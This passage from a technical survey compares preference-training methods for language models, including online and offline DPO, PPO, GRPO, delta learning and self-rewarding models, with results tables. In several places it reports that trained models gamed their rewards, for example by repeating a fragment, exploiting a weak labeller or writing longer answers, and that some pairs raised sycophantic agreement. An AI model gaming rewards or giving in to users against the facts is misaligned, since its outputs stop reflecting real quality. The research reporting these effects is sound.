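A measured gap of 10 points would mean a true gap of 25, so random mistakes by the judge would make DPO's lead look smaller than it is. But the formula caps the measured win rate at 70%, and GRPO reached 75% on summaries. The excess could be sampling error, or the judge may be more accurate when one answer is much better. The trained models may also have learned to exploit preferences that the judge shares with the reward model. Some models in the study did find degenerate ways to earn reward, and one example output repeats the fragment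 "increa" dozens of times.

### How far both methods are from the optimum

All these studies compare DPO and PPO with each other or with an SFT model. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward any method could achieve for a given reward model and KL divergence from the starting model, and compared both DPO and PPO with that limit.

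The calculation follows from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ that DPO's derivation uses. The reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Averaging it over the optimal policy's answers, and subtracting the average over the reference model's answers, removes that term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\Big]$$

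In the earlier example with two answers, $\beta$ was 0.5 and the optimal policy gave the better answer a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.5. The two divergences are 0.33 and 0.43, and $\beta$ times their sum is 0.38, which equals the rise in average reward.

Estimating this limit doesn't require training a model. The researchers sampled 10,000 answers per prompt from the starting model, scored them, and weighted each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its score. The weighted average score estimates the reward that the optimal policy would get. Repeating this for different values of $\beta$ gives the limit at different KL divergences. About 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough.

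They then trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B to respond safely to harmful prompts, using DPO, PPO and GRPO. They searched over each method's settings and kept the best run. All three earned substantially less reward than the limit at every KL divergence tested. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which AlpacaFarm had tested with $N = 1{,}024$, came close to the limit throughout.

PPO's shortfall is more surprising than DPO's, because PPO trained directly on the reward that the experiment measures. The theory that DPO and PPO reach the same model assumes that both find the optimum, and here neither did. A tie between them in practice is therefore not evidence that the theory holds.

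Best-of-N is hard to use as a replacement because it needs many samples to move far from the starting model. Its KL divergence from that model is at most about $\log N - 1$ for large $N$, so even 10,000 samples per answer allow a divergence of only about 8.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed nearly that many samples to follow the limit at the high end, which is far more computation than is practical for a deployed model. A high reward for a given KL divergence also doesn't guarantee answers that people like. In AlpacaFarm, human judges gave PPO a higher win rate than best-of-1024 sampling.

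The study does not establish the cause of the shortfall. One explanation it offers is that the training methods use far fewer of the model's own answers to each prompt than best-of-N does. Another is that the reward scores are poorly calibrated.

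## Whether sampling fresh answers closes the gap

Several teams have run the same loss on fixed and on fresh answers to find out whether gaps between DPO and PPO come from the loss or from the fresh answers PPO trains on. Fresh answers usually helped, often by a lot, and DPO with fresh answers did about as well as online reinforcement learning. But in one of the best-known studies, much of the gain depended on having a stronger model rank the answers.

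### How online DPO works

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, describe online DPO as a short loop:

1. The current model writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A labeller picks the better one. This can be a person, a reward model or a language model that reads both answers.
3. The model takes one training step on the DPO loss for this pair.
4. The updated model writes the next pair.

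Online DPO calculates the gradient as if the pair had come from a fixed dataset. Changing the model also changes which answers it will sample, but the gradient leaves out this effect.

In theory, fresh answers don't change the optimum. If the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model and the language model can represent the optimal policy, that policy minimises the loss on every pair, regardless of where the pair came from. Fresh answers matter because they change which mistakes the labeller sees. In the earlier example with three answers, no pair contained $y_3$, so a model could give it a probability of 0.9 without raising the DPO loss. If pairs were sampled from that model, 18% of them would compare $y_3$ with another answer, and the labeller would usually reject $y_3$ if it was worse. At a probability of 0.01, only 2% of pairs would make that comparison, so an answer gets more labels as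 it becomes more common.

Semi-online DPO trains on answers written by a copy of the model, which the developer updates after every $s$ training steps. Setting $s = 1$ gives online DPO, and never updating the copy gives offline DPO on the starting model's answers. The iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested on SafeRLHF is similar, with long intervals between updates. Longer intervals save time because the copy can write many answers in parallel without waiting for the latest update. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes a similar method for reinforcement learning, generating new answers while the model trains on earlier ones.

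Online DPO loses much of DPO's efficiency because it has to generate answers and have a labeller available throughout training, though it still needs no value model.

### How much depends on the labeller

In online DPO, the model being trained writes both answers in each pair, so the method always meets level 1 of "without a stronger teacher". Whether it meets level 2 depends on who ranks the answers.

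Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and used the much larger PaLM 2-L as the labeller. For comparison, they ran offline DPO on existing datasets of human preferences, with answers from other models. Human raters then compared the two results:

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
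| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

When raters saw summaries from four methods side by side, they chose online DPO's 58% of the time and offline DPO's 7%. They chose summaries from reinforcement learning on human preferences 6% of the time and from reinforcement learning on PaLM 2-L's preferences 3%. The rest were ties.

Offline and online DPO differ here in who wrote the answers, whether the answers were fresh, and who ranked them. Guo and colleagues also repeated the summary experiment with smaller labellers, which shows how much the ranking matters. The table gives online DPO's win rate against each alternative, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro.

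| Labeller | Against the SFT model | Against offline DPO | Against reinforcement learning on human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-XS (same size as the trained model) | 82.3% | 35.8% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2-S | 86.9% | 46.7% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2-L | 95.2% | 82.1% | 87.5% |

With a labeller of its own size, the model improved a great deal on its SFT version without any ranking by a stronger model. But it lost to offline DPO on human labels, although human raters saw almost no difference between the two, giving them average quality scores of 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. On this task, online DPO therefore needed the stronger labeller to gain its large lead over offline DPO.

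Fresh answers may still have helped by partly making up for PaLM 2-XS's rankings of summaries, which are probably worse than people's. An offline DPO run on fixed answers ranked by PaLM 2-L would have separated the effect of fresh answers from that of the labeller. A weaker labeller was also enough to beat offline DPO on the helpfulness task, where PaLM 2-S won 59.4% of comparisons when trained on PaLM 2-XS's rankings and 89.3% when trained on PaLM 2-L's.

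Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with the reward model they had used for reinforcement learning on PaLM 2-L's preferences. Online DPO did better than reinforcement learning, so the DPO loss was not a disadvantage in this set-up. But this version of online DPO won less than 30% of comparisons with the one in which PaLM 2-L ranked each new pair directly. Guo and colleagues suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the answers became less like those it was trained on.

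Online DPO also used far more labels. Offline DPO began to overfit at around step 3,500, and online DPO overtook it after step 4,000. By that step, at 128 prompts per step, PaLM 2-L had ranked about 512,000 pairs. At Lambert's prices, that many preferences would cost at most about $5,000 from a frontier model but at least $500,000 from people. A developer without a stronger model therefore has to, in practice, train a reward model on a smaller set of human preferences and use it to rank the fresh answers.

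A labeller can also score each answer instead of choosing between two. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, collected such scores from a labelling model and trained on them with a weighted form of SFT. They report better results than with Guo and colleagues' method, which suggests that reducing the labeller's judgement to a choice loses useful information.

### One loss on fixed and fresh answers

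Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept both the loss and the source of the preferences the same. PPO is hard to run on fixed answers, so they used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO that works either way. With the shift $s$ defined as before, its loss on a pair is:

$$\left(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

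DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two shifts grows, while IPO aims for a gap of a fixed size.

The experiment used four datasets of human preferences: Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter model, trained on the human choices, replaced people in relabelling the training pairs and judging the results. The offline run trained a 770-million-parameter model directly on the relabelled pairs. The online run trained a preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to rank fresh answers. The online run therefore had no extra information about preferences and no better labeller.

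Online training still generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Tang and colleagues had searched over settings for the offline runs but used a single configuration for the online ones, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

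The researchers then tested whether online training does better only because it sees a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, about 128,000, and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run step by step. In random order, they did little better than the ordinary offline dataset. A light shuffle did no harm, which is a good sign for semi-online training. The model seems to need pairs that resemble what it is currently writing, but they don't have to match it exactly.

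However, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training on Chatbot Arena, and also when the loss only imitated the better of two answers. With larger models, up to 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training shrank on two of three datasets, and the gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank more slowly. The importance of order may therefore be partly a weakness of small models.

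Better answers also helped offline training little. Tang and colleagues had the finished online model write both answers in each pair, then trained the SFT model offline on these pairs. The SFT model improved only slightly, even though the answers were much better than its own. Pairs with at least one answer from the SFT model worked better, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that pairing a teacher's answer with one from the SFT model is effective.

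### From offline to online DPO in steps

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the answers were refreshed and compared the results with GRPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and even their offline runs used answers from that model, so the comparison tests the effect of freshness separately from the effect of which model wrote the answers.

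For each task, the same labeller ranked the answers in every run. For mathematics, it was a program that compared the model's final answer with the correct one, so those runs meet level 2. For chat, it was Athene-RM-8B, an open reward model about the same size as the model being trained. Whether the chat runs meet level 2 depends on who ranked Athene's training data.

The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, then the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the Arena Hard score, both judged by GPT-4o. The researchers trained separate models for mathematics and chat.

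| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.5% | 49.8 |
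| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH500 and 7.4 on AlpacaEval 2, while online DPO gained 11.3 and 30.8. Sampling fresh answers every ten steps gave most of the benefit of online training on every test except Arena Hard, and in mathematics sampling every 100 steps was enough.

When DPO and GRPO both used fresh answers, neither was clearly better. Their mathematics scores differed by less than the margin of error. On Arena Hard, GRPO led by 3.9 points with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO led by 5.1 with an older version of GPT-4. Spangher and colleagues had also found little difference between online DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE on smaller models.

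The mathematics runs also help to interpret PPO's large lead on code in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, where DPO had few fresh attempts and sometimes learned from solutions that the model had not written. In the mathematics runs, each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer, both recently written by the model, and DPO kept up with reinforcement learning. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct answer with every incorrect one, instead of using one pair per prompt, but this made no substantial difference. Results could differ with a larger model or a harder task.

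Some of online DPO's gain on chat may come from having more data. The training set had only 1,000 prompts and one pass took 32 steps, so the 1,500 training steps made about 47 passes. Offline DPO reused the same answers in each pass, while online DPO sampled new ones. The researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the damage from overfitting, but they did not report an offline run with dozens of labelled pairs per prompt for comparison.

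Online DPO on chat prompts alone raised chat scores but lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Answers also grew longer during training because the Athene reward model scored longer answers higher, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a reward corrected for length. The model trained on both chat and maths prompts avoided most of the trade-off, scoring 57.3% on MATH500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

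### Why fresh answers help

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model that ranked the fresh answers had learned about preferences only from the fixed pairs. Its rankings can't contain new information about what people want, so it isn't obvious why training on them should beat training on the original pairs.

Song and colleagues explain it by coverage, since DPO doesn't penalise drift on answers outside its dataset. They tested a remedy called hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which keeps the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers:

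$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$\lambda$ sets the strength of the added penalty. Nobody has to rank the fresh answers, so any improvement must come from better control of drift. With Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69. With Pythia 1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. But Song and colleagues note that HyPO still does worse than PPO on this task. Controlling drift therefore seems to explain part of the online advantage, and ranking fresh answers seems to explain the rest.

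Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, offer another explanation, that judging an answer is easier to learn than writing one. They prove that online and offline training should reach the same result, whatever the amount or coverage of the data, if the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same rewards and both stages find their optimum. They then investigate why this equivalence fails in practice.

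The main experiment trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline run used DPO on the human-labelled pairs. For the online run, a reward model trained on the same pairs ranked 25 of the model's summaries for each post, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst. Both runs used the same loss, settings and number of steps, but the online run won clearly with GPT-4o as the judge. An online round also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

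"Online" has a narrower meaning here than in the other studies. The model wrote its answers once per round, before training began, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. The first round therefore shows the benefit of both training on the model's own answers and choosing pairs with a large difference in quality. A follow-up run helps separate these benefits from the benefit of fresh answers. Its original pairs already consisted of the SFT model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4o, and the first online round brought no clear gain over offline DPO. Training on answers from the updated model still improved results further.

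Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations:

- **More training examples.** They nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO, and the win rate hardly changed.
- **Better control of drift.** The online and offline runs used the same DPO loss, with no added KL penalty, so this can't be the whole reason for the gap.
- **A better judge.** An ordinary reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did, even though both had started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. It was also better at picking the best of several new summaries.

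To explain the last result, they argue that the rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than the procedure for writing one, and that neural networks learn simple rules from less data. Online training first learns the simple rule and then searches only among models that score well under it, while offline DPO searches among all possible models. To support this, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one was not clearly better. Shi and colleagues had made a related theoretical argument about rewards that depend on only a few features.

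Some models have trouble judging answers, though. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral-7B grade answers out of 5, and it gave about 80% of them a 4. But Mistral-7B was a general model following a grading prompt, not a reward model trained to compare answers.

Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs contained the same answers as the online run, so a simple lack of variety can't explain why offline training did worse on them. They also had the same rankings from the same preference model, so a better judge can't be the full explanation either. Lanchantin and colleagues' results also suggest this, because the same labeller ranked the answers in their offline and online runs. The model also seems to benefit from judgements of its current answers, whatever the quality of the judge.

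The test is less damaging to Song and colleagues' version of the coverage argument. They argue that the training method must control drift on the model's current answers, which training on shuffled pairs can't do. They don't claim that variety is enough. HyPO is a more direct test of their claim, and its partial success suggests that coverage and the ease of judging both contribute to the gap.

Tang and colleagues also found that their offline-trained models ranked 60% to 70% of the fixed pairs correctly, while the online models ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. A falling loss on fixed pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will write.

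### When fresh answers add little

Fresh answers should matter most when good answers are rare at the start. Suppose the SFT model gives the best kind of answer once in 1,000 answers. A fixed set of 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 answers, sampled from it will contain about 20 examples. If early training raises the rate to 1 in 50, the next 20,000 answers sampled from the updated model will contain about 400. If the SFT model already gives such an answer a third of the time, the fixed set will contain plenty of examples.

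In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), Tajwar, Singh and colleagues tested this with rewards that depended only on an answer's length. In one task, shorter answers were always better, so the best ones were very unlike what the starting model wrote. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the model already produced often. A reward model trained on fixed pairs scored the answers in both tasks, and the researchers varied how many PPO updates the model received before writing new answers.

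Sampling fresh answers more often led to faster progress and better results on a task that rewarded shorter answers, but made almost no difference on one that rewarded answers of average length. It helped most on a third task, which also rewarded short answers but where most answers in the fixed pairs were much shorter than the model's own.

Tajwar and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared algorithms. On the two tasks that rewarded short answers, DPO with fresh answers (online DPO) did better than both offline DPO and PPO. On the average-length task, all the methods performed about equally. They suggest that the DPO loss gives a strong signal by making the rejected answer less likely, and that fresh answers let it apply this signal where it is needed. They caution that online DPO won't always beat PPO.

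Length is a very simple reward, but the first task resembles ordinary preference training in that the best-rated answers are often uncommon at the start. This is because people and model judges tend to prefer longer answers than an SFT model writes, as in AlpacaFarm. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm prompts, fresher answers again led to higher rewards, this time with REINFORCE and with a method that imitates high-scoring answers.

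More recent models may leave less room for improvement. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran online DPO on four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, after SFT on the chosen answers. When Skywork, a strong open reward model, ranked Qwen3-1.7B's answers, the trained model won only about 50% to 60% of comparisons with its SFT version. The paper had no offline DPO run, so the results don't show whether fixed answers would have done worse.

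A weak labeller produced much higher scores but worse models. When DeBERTa, a small reward model, both labelled the answers and judged the results, win rates on the harmlessness task often exceeded 90%, but some of these models lost more than 10 points of average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Fresh answers had given the models more opportunities to exploit DeBERTa's mistakes.

Oh and colleagues also tested whether online DPO would improve if the labeller saw only the most informative pairs. Their method selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over choosing pairs at random, even when GPT-5 models did the ranking, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did, however, prevent some collapses in Gemma-2B. With DeBERTa doing the ranking, that model's benchmark accuracy fell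 by an average of 12 points with random pairs and 0.4 points with selected pairs.

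## How well DPO works when no stronger model supplies the pairs

Online DPO doesn't need a stronger model to write answers, but it still needs something to rank them. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed the ranking step too. They took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from an even smaller one, without checking which was better. DPO on these pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score about as much as DPO on pairs ranked by GPT-4o.

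### Small models in place of GPT-4o

The starting point was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, Ai2's 8B model after supervised fine-tuning and before preference training. In Ai2's own recipe for preference training, large models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answer about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scores the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and each pair consists of the highest-scoring answer and a lower-scoring one.

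Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced the answers. In their best dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote the chosen answers and the 1.5B version wrote the rejected ones. The table gives scores on four of the 11 benchmarks and the average across all 11. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Pairs used for DPO | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
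|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, ranked by GPT-4o | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

A lead of 0.4 points is too small to show that the weak pairs are better, but they are clearly not much worse. The results were similar on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where training on the Qwen pairs gave an average of 55.0 and training on Ai2's own pairs gave 54.8.

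The researchers then had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset. GPT-4o preferred the larger model's answer, as the original rule did, in 80.5% of pairs, and DPO on its labels gave an average score of 62.9. Using a much stronger labeller therefore gave no measurable improvement on these answers. This is hard to reconcile with Sharma and colleagues' view that the preference stage helps almost entirely because the SFT teacher was weaker than the labeller. Tülu 3's SFT data already included answers from GPT-4o, and DPO still added six points without a stronger labeller.

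In the study, DPO trained on weak pairs matched DPO trained with a teacher's help. The study did not test PPO, which might have gained more or less from the same pairs. The only other algorithm tested was SimPO, which reached 62.4.

### Learning from a difference

Two smaller experiments show how DPO can use answers that are no better than the model's own. In the first, Geng and colleagues counted the bold section headings in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's answers and trained the model on answers with fewer headings than it usually wrote.

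| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT reduced the number of headings the model wrote towards the three in its training examples. DPO trained it to prefer more headings, and the number rose far beyond anything in the data, until almost every word was a heading. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can go too far, because the pairs don't indicate how many headings are enough.

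The second experiment targeted general quality instead of a style feature. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a weaker 3B Llama model answered the same 50,000 prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. DPO then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. The 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

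No chosen answer here was better than what the model could already write, so this is the strictest test of whether a model can learn from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. The gain was only 0.4 points, which training noise could produce. The 1.1-point gap between the normal and reversed labels is more convincing.

In a pilot study, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback every answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. DPO on the remaining data raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the chosen answers lowered it to 56.1. However, GPT-4 had ranked those pairs, so the preference labels still came from a stronger model.

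### How large the difference has to be

To test how much the size of the difference matters, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B. They estimated the average quality gap in each dataset by having GPT-4o score 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The gaps in Tülu 3's pairs and the 3B-over-1.5B pairs are both larger than that, which helps to explain why the two sets performed equally well. Tülu 3's chosen answers scored higher (4.44 against 3.98), but this brought little extra benefit.

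The chosen answers still have to be good enough. Pairs with answers from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the SFT model, helped less than expected from the quality gap between their two answers.

DPO on pairs of very good answers can make a model worse. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before DPO. The probability of both answers fell during training, as in Razin and colleagues' likelihood displacement. The researchers suspect that when even the rejected answer is much better than the student's own, DPO teaches the student to avoid good behaviour.

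SFT, by contrast, helped only when the answers came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even SFT on the 72B model's answers gained less than DPO on the 3B model's answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SFT, because the starting model had already been trained with SFT on answers from GPT-4o and people.

### Why two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

The proof in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* replaces the language model with a simple classifier. Each example is a list of $d$ random numbers, and a hidden vector $\theta^*$ determines its true yes-or-no label. Every model is also a vector, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. Accuracy falls linearly from 100% at 0° to 50%, or chance, at 90°, so 80% accuracy corresponds to 36°, 70% to 54° and 60% to 72°.

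Training makes the student prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse teacher's. On average, each update moves the student in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert \theta_c \rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert \theta_r \rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Both teachers point partly towards $\theta^*$ and partly in wrong directions. Since the better teacher points more towards $\theta^*$, the subtraction leaves something that points the right way, however poor both teachers are. It also leaves a mixture of their errors. Moving along $v$ improves the student at first if

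$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\, E \;>\; 0$$

Here $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with $\theta^*$, and $E$ measures how closely the errors in $v$ align with the student's. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $E$ is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the theorem implies that at least 90% of teacher pairs will help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

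However, the guaranteed improvement is small. If the three models have the same accuracies as before and their errors are exactly perpendicular, the first term of the condition is $0.279 \times 0.345$, or about 0.096, and $E$ is zero, so the student improves. But its accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training about twice as far as the peak erases the whole gain, and with unlimited training the accuracy falls towards 57%, because the teachers' errors accumulate too.

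The proof explains why training moves the model in the right direction and why stopping early matters, but not why Tülu gained six points. It also uses a simpler loss than DPO's, with no reference model to limit how far the model drifts.

### How much outside help remained

The 3B model and the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had nearly equal average scores (57.5 and 57.2), but the 3B model was often much better on individual subjects. It beat the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks, including MATH, where it scored 63.1 and the student scored 31.2. Those seven benchmarks account for about 85% of the total gain from DPO. So a stronger model wrote the chosen answers in mathematics, and the best dataset meets level 1 of "without a stronger teacher" only if strength is measured by average score.

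Copying a stronger model can't explain all of the gains. On GSM8K, the trained model scored 83.4, above both its starting score and the 3B model's 77.7. On IFEval, it rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although the 3B model scored only 64.0.

The pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B make a cleaner test because the 1.5B model was better than the student only on MATH. DPO on these pairs raised the overall average by 2.1 points and the average of the other ten benchmarks by just over one point. This is evidence of improvement without a stronger teacher in the pairs, but the gain is about a fifth of the main reported gain.

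None of the Tülu runs meets level 3, because GPT-4o wrote some of the SFT answers. DPO may have brought out abilities that the model had picked up from GPT-4o but did not use consistently. Ruling this out would require a run that starts from an SFT model trained only on human-written examples.

A developer at the frontier can at least use the recipe, since it needs only weaker models, which every developer has. The self-over-weaker experiment comes closest to this situation, and it produced a gain of 0.4.

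### What else the pairs teach

When the pairs come from two models of different sizes, the model trained with DPO also learns differences between them other than quality. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests. After DPO on pairs of their answers, Tülu's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. DPO on Tülu 3's own pairs also lowered the score, but only to 79.1.

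Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a similar effect in Olmo 3 7B, a later Ai2 model. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers, and counted how often a model switched to a wrong one. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. About half of the DPO pairs paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels reduced it to 0.6%.

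Almost none of the training conversations contained a user's objection, so no filter for bad examples would have caught this. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of the increase. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on different teacher pairs and found that the ratio of the two teachers' rates predicted the student's rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$).

Training on pairs from only two models can also fail to improve quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of pairs using Ai2's prompts for its 1B model. With answers from many models ranked by a judge model, DPO raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. With answers from a single pair of models, it lowered the average by 0.14 points. Other student models with up to 8 billion parameters also did better when trained on the judge-ranked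 pairs.

They blame features of style that identify the writer. If the larger model uses a feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, anyone who looks only at that feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone identify the chosen answer 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models, the one that uses bullet points most often is sometimes on the rejected side, so the shortcut gets weaker. In the experiments, the models learned to tell chosen answers from rejected ones much more accurately in single-writer pairs than in judged pairs, without getting better at the benchmarks.

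Taking the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average score for three of four student models. Gemma2-2B's gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. But the results stayed well below those with judged pairs.

It is unclear why Curci and colleagues found little benefit when Geng and colleagues had found a large one. Length may be part of the reason. Qwen3-4B's chosen answers were longer than the rejected ones in 82% of pairs, so a model could simply learn to write longer answers, whereas the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average. But OLMo 2 pairs with no such length difference also gave poor results. The method's success seems to depend on which two models a developer picks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure, in which training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers from a 7B search model over those from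 the 3B version lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

Results on reasoning tasks are more favourable. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on mathematics with pairs from a 7B model and a 3B model. DPO on these unchecked pairs worked about as well as DPO on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 that a program had sorted into correct and incorrect. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

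A control experiment by Lee and colleagues makes that result harder to interpret. They also built pairs from one 4B model's solutions in every combination of right and wrong. The student's score rose from about 71.1% before training to between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Alternatively, part of the gain may come from DPO training on mathematics in general, whichever solution is marked as chosen.

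### Models that rank their own answers

A developer can also let the model judge its own work. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began with Llama 2 70B and human-written data from the Open Assistant project. SFT on 3,200 example answers taught the model to respond, and 1,630 examples of scoring taught it to judge. The model had written the reasoning in the scoring examples itself, and the researchers kept only those whose scores matched people's rankings. Each round then had four steps:

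1. Llama 2 Chat 70B writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each.
3. The same model scores every answer out of 5, three times, and averages the scores.
4. DPO trains the model on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

| | After SFT | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
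| MT-Bench, overall | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

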